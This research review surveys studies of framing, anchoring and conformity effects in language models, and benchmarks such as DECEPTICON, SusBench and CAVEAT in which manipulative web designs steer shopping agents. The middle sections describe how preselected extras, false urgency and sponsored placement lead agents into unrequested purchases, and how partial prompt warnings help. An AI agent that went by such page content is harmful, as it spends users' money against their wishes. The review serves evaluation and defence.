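The best-known evidence that some models resist framing comes from Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026). *Mind the (DH) Gap!* gave 20 models and 360 people choices between pairs of gambles, and found that models trained to reason were largely insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive. However, the experiment compared winning money with losing it, rather than wording the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

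In one pair, option A was an 80 percent chance of winning $5,000 and option B was a certain $3,500. In the loss version, A was an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000 and B was a certain loss of $3,500. Ge and colleagues scored consistency as follows:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |P(choose A, gains) − (1 − P(choose A, losses))|

The score is highest when a player reverses its choice between gains and losses. A player who wants the highest average payoff should do this, because the gamble wins or loses $4,000 on average, which makes it the better choice for gains and the worse one for losses. But the bias people typically show also produces a reversal.

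| Player | Winning | Losing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average payoff | Gambles | Accepts the certain loss | 1 |
| Avoids risk for gains and seeks it for losses | Takes the certain gain | Gambles | 1 |
| Always gambles | Gambles | Gambles | 0 |

A player with the textbook human bias therefore gets a perfect score on this pair. This may explain why people seemed much less affected by framing than conversational models did, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

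The experiment does show that reasoning models calculate. The choices of the leading ones correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a player who always maximises the average payoff, compared with 0.14 for people. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups of models. A model that calculates averages should make the same choice under either wording when one option has the higher average. In the outbreak problem the averages are equal, so calculating them doesn't favour either option.

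Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, so their results do not show whether such models are immune to framing. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning models are not immune in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found to be consistent, changed its advice in 33 percent of comparisons, as did GPT-5. GPT-4o Mini did so in 63 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23 percent. The scenarios gave probabilities but mostly did not say how much the user valued each outcome, so the models could not choose by comparing average payoffs.

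### A vote on survival

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest shift. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models to vote for option A or option B. Anyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B survive only if enough others choose it too.

| Your choice | Most people choose A | Most people choose B |
|---|---|---|
| A | You survive | You survive |
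| B | You die | You survive |

One prompt described the vote from the individual's side, with the words "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other described it from the group's side, with the words "everyone will survive" if more than half chose B. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, for 3,280 responses. Models chose B 4.3 percent of the time with the individual wording and 68.8 percent of the time with the group wording.

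| Model family | Models | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

The shift is broad, and only DeepSeek's change was not statistically significant. However, the GPT, Qwen and Claude families supply 47 of the 82 models and so dominate the average. The Claude models never chose A under the group wording, and their other responses were refusals or unclear answers.

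The two prompts have nearly the same rules, but the group wording omits the statements that every living human is voting and that people who choose A are safe. The model has to infer that A is safe. Both prompts mention survival and death, so comparing them does not test gains against losses.

The wording could also give a voter a good reason to switch to B. Someone who wants everybody to live should choose B if enough others are likely to do so. A prompt that emphasises "everyone will survive" may make that more likely, at least if the other voters read the same prompt. The evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of responses, because the researchers used a setting that makes a model's repeated answers very similar and tested only one version of each wording.

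The shift was smaller in responses with visible reasoning. With the group wording, Wang and Zhang found that models chose B in 81 percent of responses without visible reasoning and in 25 percent of those with it. With the individual wording, the figures were 5 percent and 0.3 percent. The comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of responses may come from different mixes of models, so reasoning may not explain the difference.

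### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can also assume an answer. The assumption gives the model a hint, which may be wrong, so the question is not equivalent to one without it. For *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), experts in law, finance, medicine and robotics prepared 756 cases with known answers. In one, a person asks whom to name in a small claims case against a national chain. The correct category is "courts", but a user might ask, "Is this a consumer question?"

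Nine open models answered 55 to 62 percent of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. When the question named the right answer, accuracy was between 67 and 90 percent. When it named a wrong one, accuracy ranged from 28 percent for Mistral 7B to 61 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. The 8B version of Llama scored only 34 percent with a wrong answer named.

Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no question about any case correctly. This is a strict standard, because each case had at least 54 such questions. A model that made random errors on 5 percent of questions would get all 54 right only about 6 percent of the time.

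In a task closer to an agent's work, GPT-4.1 Mini planned household chores for a simulated robot. It completed 56 percent of the task with neutral instructions, 58 percent when the phrasing suggested the right interpretation, and 53 percent when the phrasing suggested a wrong one. The effect was much smaller than in the multiple-choice test.

Like an anchor, a user's suggestion can be a reasonable hint. Following it is harder to defend when everything needed for the answer is in the prompt, as in the arithmetic problems that Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) used in *More or Less Wrong*. Their 300 problems describe how much two people spend, travel or do, and the model has to answer whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. The researchers added the word "more", "less" or "equal" to the question or to a sentence near it, and measured errors in each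 direction:

error towards "more" = wrong "more" answers / problems where "more" is wrong

When the six models had to answer immediately, they generally made more errors that matched the word added to the question. They rarely answered "equal" wrongly after a neutral question, but adding "equal" to the question raised the rate of that error to as much as 94 percent. When the models could reason freely before answering, most error rates fell below 30 percent.

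In some errors, the model did the sum correctly but chose the wrong label. When models had to put their reasoning and answer into a fixed format, they sometimes worked out that the second person spent more, then reported that the first person spent "less". That answer is true, but it describes the wrong person. An agent that fills in forms or calls tools could make the same mistake after reasoning correctly.

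### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Emotional stories had almost no effect on models' decisions in Chun and Elkins (2026), *The Paradox of Robustness*. Eight models acted as officials deciding loan applications, grade appeals and emergency-room priority under written rules. In one case, a mortgage applicant had a credit score of 672 when the rules required 680. Some prompts added a vivid account of the applicant's hardship, and others added a neutral passage of similar length on a topic such as a botanical garden. Neither addition changes the credit score, so the right decision is still to refuse the loan.

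Across more than 14,000 decisions, the hardship stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.4). The models' answers did depend on the facts. When the researchers changed a decisive one, such as by raising the score to 700, the models responded correctly 82 percent of the time overall and at least 97 percent of the time in most of the financial and medical cases.

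In the main experiment, the prompts instructed the models to ignore such stories. Without that instruction, the shift was still only 1.0 point. When Chun and Elkins also removed the rules against considering personal stories and placed the story among the case facts, the shift was 2.4 points, though this estimate is less certain (interval −1.1 to 5.8). In an extension to immigration cases, the shift was small but statistically significant at 0.8 points, and it was 6.1 points for Llama 3 8B.

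Chun and Elkins describe the main effect as roughly 100 times smaller than in people. But the human figures come from other studies, including research on jurors who heard evidence they were supposed to disregard. No people decided the same loan or triage cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A likely reason for the contrast with the outbreak problem is that the rules and facts settled the answer here. A score of 672 is below 680 whatever else the letter contains, and the story doesn't change that number. Gain and loss wording changes how the deciding fact itself is described. Neither option in the outbreak problem is better on average, so even a slight preference created by the wording can decide the choice. Even when the facts settle the answer, wording can mislead a model that has to respond before working it out, as in the arithmetic problems.

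If this explanation is right, emotional stories should matter more when the rules leave room for judgement. Chun and Elkins tested three such cases and found an average shift of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The largest shift, 8.2 points, came from a grade appeal in which the model had to judge whether a student had made "substantial progress". This fits the explanation, but the interval runs from −1.5 to 17.9 points, so the result is too uncertain to confirm it.

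## Do manipulative web pages mislead agents more often than people?

The evidence is split. In one large benchmark, manipulative pages misled agents about twice as often as people. In another, people and agents both failed about a third of the time. Three models appear in both benchmarks, so the choice of models alone can't explain the difference. The results are more consistent for preselected boxes. People often leave them ticked, and most agents do so more often.

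Unlike ordinary defaults and stock notices, dark patterns serve the site at the user's expense. In preselection, the site ticks an option that benefits it, such as a protection plan, and the user has to notice and untick it. In false urgency, the site invents a reason to hurry, such as a countdown on an offer that will still be valid after the countdown ends. A low-stock notice gives the buyer information only if it is true, and an agent looking at the page usually can't tell whether it is.

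### Two benchmarks, two answers

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, assembled 700 web tasks, each with a dark pattern that a careful user could avoid. They generated 600 on mock websites and took 100 from saved copies of real ones. A task might ask for a bouquet under $30 on a site where premium shipping is already selected. They recorded separately whether the agent reached the user's goal and whether the pattern worked, so buying the right bouquet with an unrequested vase counts as both. They ran six agents ten times on each task and recruited 200 people to do the same tasks without telling them about the dark patterns.

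On the generated tasks, the patterns worked on agents from 59.6 percent (o3) to 78.5 percent (GPT-4o) of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for people. On the real pages, they worked on agents 55.0 to 71.4 percent of the time and on people 33.4 percent of the time. The tasks themselves were easy, since every agent completed at least 98 percent of them when Cuvin and colleagues removed the patterns from the generated pages.

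*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) found that agents and people avoided dark patterns at similar rates. The five agents avoided between 62.4 and 68.3 percent of the patterns, and the 29 people avoided 67.5 percent. The benchmark has 313 tasks on 55 live websites, including Amazon and Starbucks, and covers nine types of pattern. A browser extension inserted a pattern into the page as it loaded, and 25 of the 29 people believed that the patterns came from the websites.

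The table shows how often the patterns worked, for the categories that the two benchmarks share and for some that they don't.

| Type of pattern | DECEPTICON, people | DECEPTICON, agents | SusBench, people | SusBench, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (DECEPTICON) or preselection (SusBench) | 55% | 50–86% | 56% | 63–87% |
| Social proof | 18% | 60–94% | 9% | 6–7% |
| Forced action | 34% | 46–72% | 8% | 8–17% |
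| Urgency | 23% | 50–88% | not tested | not tested |
| Obstruction | 44% | 86–100% | not tested | not tested |
| All types | 31% | 60–79% | 33% | 32–38% |

Social proof means claims about what other customers do, forced action makes an unrelated step look compulsory, and obstruction makes a task such as cancelling needlessly hard. Sneaking includes preselection, as well as hidden fees and items that the site adds to the basket.

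In SusBench, people avoided the preselected option 44.1 percent of the time. All five agents avoided it less often, with rates from 13.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.7 percent for GPT-5. No single agent differed significantly from people after Guo and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the samples were small. The published percentages and margins of error imply about 34 human trials and about 30 for each agent. The five agents together avoided preselection in about 25 percent of trials, 19 points below the human rate, so a real difference is likely, though its size is uncertain.

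### Why the results differ

DECEPTICON and SusBench both tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Manipulative patterns worked on these models 71, 76 and 68 percent of the time in DECEPTICON, but 32, 36 and 34 percent of the time in SusBench when they ran in an agent called Browser Use.

DECEPTICON's patterns might be unusually good at fooling agents because agents helped to produce them. Gemini models wrote the mock sites and the patterns, and an agent then attempted each task. Cuvin and colleagues could have used those attempts to make the patterns more effective over repeated rounds, but they ran only one round to avoid tailoring the patterns to agents. Human checkers then discarded almost 70 percent of the candidates. The tasks from real websites also count against this explanation. Agents helped to find those patterns, but designers had made them for people, and they still worked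 on agents in more than half of the attempts.

The mix of categories also explains little. SusBench has no category for urgency or obstruction, and DECEPTICON's agents did much worse than people in both. Leaving out these two categories and weighting the rest by their number of tasks lowers GPT-5's rate in DECEPTICON from 71 to 65 percent and people's from 31 to 30 percent, so the gap shrinks only from 40 points to 35.

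How the benchmarks count failed runs matters more. SusBench leaves out runs in which the agent never encountered the manipulative pattern or never responded to it, while DECEPTICON keeps every run. Cuvin and colleagues ran a smaller test on 60 DECEPTICON tasks with two agents that also appear in SusBench, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own computer-use agents. The table compares the results.

| Agent | Pattern worked in SusBench | Pattern worked in DECEPTICON | Neither goal nor pattern in DECEPTICON | DECEPTICON rate without those runs |
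|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4) | 38% | 47% | 28% | 64% |
| OpenAI's agent | 36% | 42% | 38% | 68% |

The raw rates are only 5 to 9 points apart, but the two benchmarks count runs differently. Some of the DECEPTICON runs that ended in neither outcome probably failed before the agent reached the pattern, and SusBench would have left those out. In others, the agent may have resisted the pattern and then failed for another reason, and SusBench would have counted those as successes. The comparable DECEPTICON rate therefore lies between the third column and the last. Counting the runs the same way would widen the gap between the benchmarks for these two agents, so the difference in counting cannot explain the gap.

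That leaves the design of the tasks and the software around the model. The tasks differ most clearly in how they use social proof. In SusBench's published example, a line about other customers appears above the buttons "Start free trial" and "No, thanks". The user asked for something else, so the agent can decline the trial and continue. In DECEPTICON, such claims can be directly relevant to the choice the user left to the agent. One task asks for "the best Air Fryer" without defining "best". An agent that relies on popularity there fails under the benchmark's rules, but agents in the mock shops used labels as tie-breakers in much the same way. Part of the gap in DECEPTICON may therefore exist because agents used weak evidence when the request gave them nothing better. People may have relied on their own tastes instead.

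SusBench's total also understates some differences between people and agents, because it includes types of design on which nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails, which bring the two averages closer together. Both people and agents avoided almost every design that merely made one button more prominent, and both did badly when a fee was hidden behind a link. The benchmark counts the hidden fee as having misled the user if the user doesn't click the link.

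An agent's scaffold, the software that shows the model a page and carries out its clicks, can greatly affect how often the agent is misled. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six agents, all using GPT-4o, on four mock websites with 14 dark patterns. A single pattern worked 41 percent of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 12 to 72 percent across agents. This counts against the view of Cuvin and colleagues that susceptibility depends mainly on the model.

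The scaffold also affects which manipulative patterns work. In SusBench, Browser Use agents, which read the page's code as well as a screenshot, avoided at least 93 percent of pop-up advertisements. The two agents that saw only screenshots avoided 66 percent, apparently because some close buttons were faint. But the screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons. They avoided 84 percent, compared with 45 to 69 percent for Browser Use, which sometimes cut the word "Advertisement" out of the part of the image it marked as a button.

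### When failure looks like resistance

Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more susceptible to manipulative patterns. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models that can read images, and ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with three different limits on reasoning tokens. The patterns worked 38.5 percent of the time on the smallest Qwen model (3 billion parameters) and 73.7 percent of the time on the largest (72 billion).

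But the small model also rarely did what the user wanted. An agent that gets stuck on the first page cannot leave a box ticked at the checkout. The published figures give a minimum for how often this sort of failure happened:

share of runs ending in neither outcome ≥ 100% − share that reached the goal − share in which the pattern worked

| Model | Reached the goal | Pattern worked | Ended in neither (at least) |
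|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 11.7% | 38.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11.5% | 58.8% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 23.2% | 72.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 38.6% | 73.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 tokens | 16.4% | 37.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 38.5% | 57.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 26.9% | 71.2% | 1.9% |

The paper's appendix reports success rates for the pattern of 43.8 percent with the 3B model and 38.5 percent with Gemini at 256 tokens. The last column uses those figures because they give the lower minimum.

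Excluding the runs that ended in neither outcome, the pattern worked at least 76 percent of the time on the 3B model and at least 73 percent on the 72B model. The size trend could therefore come entirely from small models failing early. It could also be partly real, because a small model may have avoided some patterns before failing at something else. Early failure could also explain the low rates for two other small models. Patterns worked on Nemotron Nano 12B and UI-TARS 7B only 23 percent of the time, but at least 65 percent of their runs ended in neither outcome.

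Some of the evidence on reasoning is stronger. When Gemini's reasoning budget rose from 256 to 2,048 tokens, it reached the goal more often and also fell for more patterns, perhaps simply because it got further. From 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, it fell for more patterns but reached the goal less often. Early failure cannot explain that change, because very few runs at either setting ended in neither outcome. In the air fryer task, a pop-up with a "SECURE IT NOW!" button warned that one fryer would soon be gone. With 256 tokens, Gemini closed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different fryer. With 16,384 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the message might be a clue to a worthwhile product and bought the advertised fryer. OpenAI's o3 showed no clear trend, falling for patterns at a rate of 67 percent at low reasoning effort and 70 percent at high.

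To see how weak agents avoided patterns, Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which an agent failed its task without falling for the pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck or failed before reaching the part of the task where the pattern could take effect. Their published results also make it possible to compare agents on only the tasks each one completed.

| Agent (all with GPT-4o) | Pattern worked, all runs | Completed the task | Pattern worked, completed tasks only |
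|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 56% | 72% |
| Browser Use | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 46% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 19% | 31% |
| WebArena | 15% | 23% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 30% | 28% |

Even when they finished the task, the weaker agents fell for fewer patterns, so early failure does not fully explain their lower rate. But they may have finished mainly the easier tasks, where the patterns were easier to avoid.

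Results on a newer benchmark, *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), show the opposite for both model size and reasoning. The benchmark has nine mock marketplaces, in which exactly one product meets all the user's requirements and is best on every stated preference. The marketplace uses eight methods to steer agents towards other products without stating anything false. With all eight methods active and at low reasoning effort, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 never bought the best product. The middle version bought it 11.7 percent of the time and the largest, Sol, 51.7 percent.

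CAVEAT and DECEPTICON have opposite scoring problems. A weak agent that gets lost never triggers a manipulative pattern, so it looks resistant in DECEPTICON. It also never buys the best product, so it looks susceptible in CAVEAT. Neither benchmark's trend across model sizes can therefore show how susceptible small models are.

The result for reasoning effort is cleaner. At low effort and without steering, Sol bought the best product every time, so it could do the tasks. With steering, raising the effort from low to high increased its success from 51.7 to 90.0 percent. Sol is a much newer model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its tasks had clear criteria that it could check. Longer reasoning may help when there is a right answer to find, but do harm when the agent has little to consider except the sales message. In a catalogue of 2,112 products, however, steering reduced Sol's success at high effort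 from 90 percent to zero, because Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results every time.

### Ticked boxes and false urgency

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared six agents with 22 people on 16 dark patterns, each on its own mock website. One site had a box, ticked by default, that consented to sharing the user's information. Four agents left it ticked. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped to ask the user, as their makers had designed them to do before sensitive actions. People working alone unticked the box only a third of the time.

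Some of the agents that left the box ticked had noticed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both mentioned it in their reasoning, and one of them took the existing tick to mean that it didn't need to do anything. Cuvin and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent buying a 3D printer had been warned about dark patterns. It noticed that the site had preselected express shipping for almost ten dollars, but still went on to the checkout. These agents read the page correctly but did not treat the ticked option as a decision they had to make. In the basket game, by contrast, agents had to say yes or no.

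The user's request can make it right to leave a box ticked. One of SusBench's sample tasks tells the agent to order a pizza and keep all other options as default. An agent that unticked a preselected extra would be disobeying that instruction. In the DECEPTICON examples, the user never mentions shipping or extras, so an agent that pays for them is spending money with no sign that the user wants them.

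False urgency produced much less consistent results. In DECEPTICON, it worked on GPT-4o 70.8 percent of the time, on Gemini 2.5 Pro 87.5 percent, and on people 22.7 percent. In the study by Tang and colleagues, however, all six agents and nearly all the people avoided both the urgency pattern and the scarcity pattern. That study tested each pattern on only one website, and the agents rarely identified any pattern as manipulative. For example, when GPT-4o avoided an emotional appeal on another site, it explained only that it was choosing the first reasonably priced item.

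GPT-4o's high rate in DECEPTICON is compatible with the low price it put on low stock in the earlier test, about 1.6 percent. DECEPTICON records whether the agent took the promoted option, not how much the user lost by it, so a slight preference that only breaks ties can produce as high a rate as a strong one. The pop-ups could also offer a button to secure the item immediately, unlike a sentence in a product description.

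In CAVEAT, users state clear criteria and one product is always best. When Li and colleagues turned on one method at a time, the scarcity and popularity messages together lowered Sol's success by at most 10 points, while sponsored placement lowered it by 36.7 points and a biased search ranking by 25. This supports the view that urgency matters most when an agent has no better reason to choose, although Sol is also more capable than the models in the other studies. Preselected options and bundles also lowered success by at most 10 points, but that figure is harder to interpret because the score depends on which product the agent buys. An agent could leave an unwanted extra ticked and still succeed.

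### Do warnings help?

Cuvin and colleagues tried two defences on four of their agents. In the first, the prompt defined the main kinds of dark pattern, gave examples and warned the agent to avoid them. This lowered the average rate at which the patterns worked from 75 to 63 percent. In the second, they also told the agent which kind of pattern was on the site and how to avoid it, and the rate fell to 46 percent. That is still well above the 31 percent for people, who had received no warning.

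The second figure is probably optimistic. The researchers assumed that a separate model would always identify the pattern correctly, but the detectors they tested found it at some point in only 63 to 73 percent of tasks. The warnings about urgency and social proof also told the agent to pick any item without the suspicious message. Doing so reliably scores well on the benchmark, but in a real shop it would make an agent reject good products because they were popular or really were selling out.

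Ersoy and colleagues found a similar limit in a smaller test with two scenarios. Step-by-step instructions for avoiding the particular pattern on the site lowered the pattern's success rate from about 63 to 43 percent. In the study by Tang and colleagues, human supervision helped more with boxes ticked by default. People who watched recordings of Operator doing the task avoided the bad default 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when they did the task themselves. But people supervising the agent tended to watch only what it was doing and noticed less of the rest of the page.

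### Are sellers already writing for agents?

Designers made nearly all of these patterns to influence people. Websites may also change in ways that influence agents but that people hardly notice. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) call these changes mecha-nudges in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. They looked for signs of them in more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. About one million of the listings dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

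The researchers first had GPT-5 Mini decide whether to select or pass on each listing. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict those decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it. The difference shows how much the text reveals about the agent's decision:

usable information = average log₂ P(decision, given the text) − average log₂ P(decision, without the text)

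The data contained equal numbers of both decisions, so without the text, the best prediction gives each a 50 percent probability. A text that made the decision certain would provide 1 bit of information. Listings from before ChatGPT provided 0.645 bits on average, and later ones provided 0.143 bits more, which is 40 percent of the largest possible increase. The model typically gave the agent's actual decision a probability of about 78 percent for the earlier listings and about 86 percent for the later ones.

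The measure was flat before ChatGPT's release and rose sharply afterwards. It then declined, and began to rise again after October 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search live web pages. Frey and Ethayarajh tested some other explanations. When they had GPT-5 Mini reword old listings without changing the facts, the information rose by only 0.018 bits, so the spread of AI-written text is unlikely to be the main cause. Descriptions of prescription drugs, which follow standard templates, showed no change. In a survey, people's own decisions became no more predictable from the newer listings (a change of −0.015 bits, interval −0.044 to 0.014).

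These results show that sellers' text now better predicts what an agent will decide, not that it makes the agent more likely to buy. A word such as "junk", for example, makes a rejection easier to predict. The data also cannot show why the text changed. Sellers may have written for agents on purpose, copied successful competitors, or changed their descriptions for unrelated reasons. The listings all come from a November 2025 snapshot, so the older ones are those that were still online years later, and they may not be typical of their time.

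Some evidence suggests that the change increases sales. Among newer listings, each additional bit was associated with 15.5 percent more customer reviews, a rough proxy for sales, after the researchers accounted for the seller and the age of the listing. At that rate, the average increase of 0.143 bits corresponds to only about 2 percent more reviews. To find out whether sellers can steer agents this way, researchers would have to create different versions of the same listings and record which ones agents buy from.

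## Are models showing a bias or repeating a famous experiment?

Whether a model is showing a bias or repeating a famous experiment depends on the effect. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B showed no framing effect or conformity until the prompt named the experiment, and then it showed both strongly. Anchoring did not depend on the name. Other models respond to wording and context in tasks that reproduce no classic study, so recall of famous experiments cannot explain all of these effects.

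Models learn from books, papers and websites that describe the classic experiments together with their results, which makes their answers to those experiments hard to interpret. Suppose a model prefers the certain option when the disease problem mentions lives saved. It may have a general tendency that would also affect unfamiliar choices. It may have recognised the problem and given the answer expected of a participant. Or it may be reproducing familiar text without identifying the source. Only a general tendency gives much reason to expect the same behaviour when the model makes a purchase.

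*Machine Psychology* (2023) warned early on that models might be repeating famous experiments. Many researchers had given them the original questions from psychology studies. The paper recommended changing the wording, characters and order, or using a program to generate new tasks.

Yechiam and Tarabeih have shown that reading about a bias can be enough to produce it. For *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026), they offered GPT-4o coin tosses that either won $6 or lost an amount between $2 and about $10. They used its answers to measure loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains:

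loss aversion = ½ × (6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted)

A loss aversion score of about 1 means that gains and losses count equally, and a model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 scores 1.35. GPT-4o scored 1.09 when it was given nothing to read. It scored 1.79 after reading the abstract of a review that put people's loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 after reading one that put it at 1.07.

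GPT-4o was prompted to answer using only the information in the abstract, which would explain why it copied those figures. A second test is more informative because it seems to have had no such instruction. When GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were given a description of a fictional experiment, their choices shifted towards those of its participants, by about the same amount whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583. In both tests the description was in the prompt, so neither shows that papers in the training data have the same effect.

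### What happens when the prompt names the experiment

Bose built PsyAgentBench to separate these explanations. One of its tasks is adapted from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people secretly working with the experimenter give the same wrong answer about which of three lines matches a reference line, and then the participant answers. In Bose's version, five scripted agents write their answers into a shared transcript before the model replies.

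Half of the prompts name the experiment, for instance by telling the model it is in a replication of Asch's study. The other half present the same task as routine work. Bose also varied the content. Some prompts use the textbook version, and others keep its structure but replace Asch's lines with strings of made-up symbols, the disease with a fictional logistics failure, and real quantities with invented ones. A model that only repeats the textbook result should show a smaller effect on the invented content.

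The released data contain 41,904 trials. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B on four of the effects. Sunk cost bias is the tendency to continue with a project because of money already spent on it.

| Effect | Textbook, unnamed | Invented, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity (share of wrong answers) | 0% | 0% | 83% | 39% | about 37% |
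| Anchoring (index) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Framing (gap in safe choices, points) | 2 | 2 | 62 | 79 | about 50 |
| Sunk cost (rise in continuing, points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 35 |

In the conformity test, gpt-oss-120B seems to have been acting out the famous experiment. It went along with the group only when the prompt named the experiment. When it did, it stated the correct answer first and then overrode it, so it had not misjudged the lines. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

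In the framing task, when the prompt didn't name the experiment, gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option nearly every time under both the gain and loss wordings. When the prompt did name it, the model still chose the safe option 99 percent of the time in the gain version of the textbook problem, but only 38 percent of the time in the loss version. The whole effect therefore came from the model gambling more on the loss version, as textbooks would lead one to expect.

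Simple recall doesn't explain why the gap was larger on invented content. A model that had memorised the figures for the disease problem should match them most closely on that problem, and the figures should help it less with a story about logistics. But a model could still have learned the general lesson that people gamble to avoid losses, and apply it to any story. The difference between 62 and 79 points may also reflect the particular stories, because Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

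The conformity results fit recall better. With invented symbols, gpt-oss-120B showed less than half the effect it had shown with Asch's lines. The larger Llama model would have seemed to replicate Asch's result if it had been tested only on his lines, where it conformed in 46 percent of trials when the prompt both named the experiment and described the model as agreeable. It conformed in only 4 percent when symbols replaced the lines.

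Anchoring is the best evidence that models don't just act out whatever experiment the prompt names. When gpt-oss-120B knew a fact, telling it that it was in a study of anchoring bias did not change its typical estimate. For invented quantities, its estimate was very close to the anchor whether or not the prompt named the study. This may be sensible, since nobody can know the output of an imaginary commodity and the anchor is the only number available. People usually fall in between, because they partly know the answer and rely partly on the anchor. Bose did not test quantities that the model partly knew, where it would be easiest to distinguish bias from a reasonable use of hints.

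The row of zeros for sunk cost is less informative than it looks. The prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project would be more cost-effective. A model that follows that advice has no reason to consider past spending, and a less clear case might have produced a different result.

### Why the label is hard to interpret

A name such as "conformity experiment" identifies the study and also reveals which behaviour the experimenter is looking for, and models learn to produce the behaviour a prompt seems to call for. The jump from 0 to 83 percent therefore shows that gpt-oss-120B can produce conformity on request, but not that it would recognise Asch's experiment unaided and change its behaviour. The textbook framing result suggests that it would not, since that problem was famous enough to recognise without being named and still produced almost no effect.

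Bose, the study's only author, proposes giving a model the disease problem while telling it that it is taking part in an anchoring study. If the framing effect appeared only when the experiment was named correctly, the name's meaning would matter, but if it appeared under any name, being told about an experiment would be enough to produce it. Bose has not run this test, and ran every task except conformity on gpt-oss-120B alone. The table therefore describes one model in detail and is weak evidence about others.

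Although the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B depends on a label, other models show large framing effects without one. The wording greatly changed how models voted in the survival dilemma that Wang and Zhang used, although neither prompt mentioned an experiment. It also changed much of the advice models gave in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

The tasks differ as well as the models, and in both of those studies the wording may have given models a reason to change their answers. gpt-oss-120B also favored Bose's safe option so strongly that a moderate effect of the wording might not have shown. A slightly better gamble would have made an effect easier to detect.

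### Does recognising a study make a model copy it?

*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) asked models, after they had completed a study, whether they recognised it and could name its authors or the type of experiment. One study was Joshua Knobe's, which found that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. One model identified the source in every run and gpt-oss-120B did so in 5 percent of runs, yet both reproduced the human result almost perfectly. In the trust game, where one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back, both models usually identified the experiment but failed to reproduce what people do.

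In a larger collection, recognition also poorly predicted how closely models matched people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on everyday reasoning. It gave models the materials without internet access and asked for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the title exactly right in 29 of 175 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5. The closeness of a model's guess to the right title correlated only weakly with how well its answers matched people's (about 0.1 for each of three models), and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

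Neither check rules out learning from published studies. A model can learn a result from many summaries without being able to give the paper's title. Most of the experiments in CogGym are also much less famous than the disease problem. The two checks are mainly evidence against the idea that a model first identifies a study and then imitates its participants.

Familiar wording might influence a model even when the model does not identify the experiment. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) made small edits to 30 moral scenarios from published studies, changing the meaning but keeping most of the words. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him". Changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average rating from −2.9, clearly immoral, to 0.5. GPT-4o Mini's rating barely changed, from −3.9 to −3.8. It also rated closing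 a lift door on an elderly mosquito as almost as immoral as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

GPT-4o Mini may reasonably have taken "shave" for a typing error. It did respond to some edits. When the story was changed so that a student copied a classmate's notes instead of an exam answer sheet, the model's rating rose by 1.4 points and people's rose by 1.0. The ratings suggest that a small model from 2024 sometimes relied on the familiar version of a story, but they concern moral judgements, not purchases.

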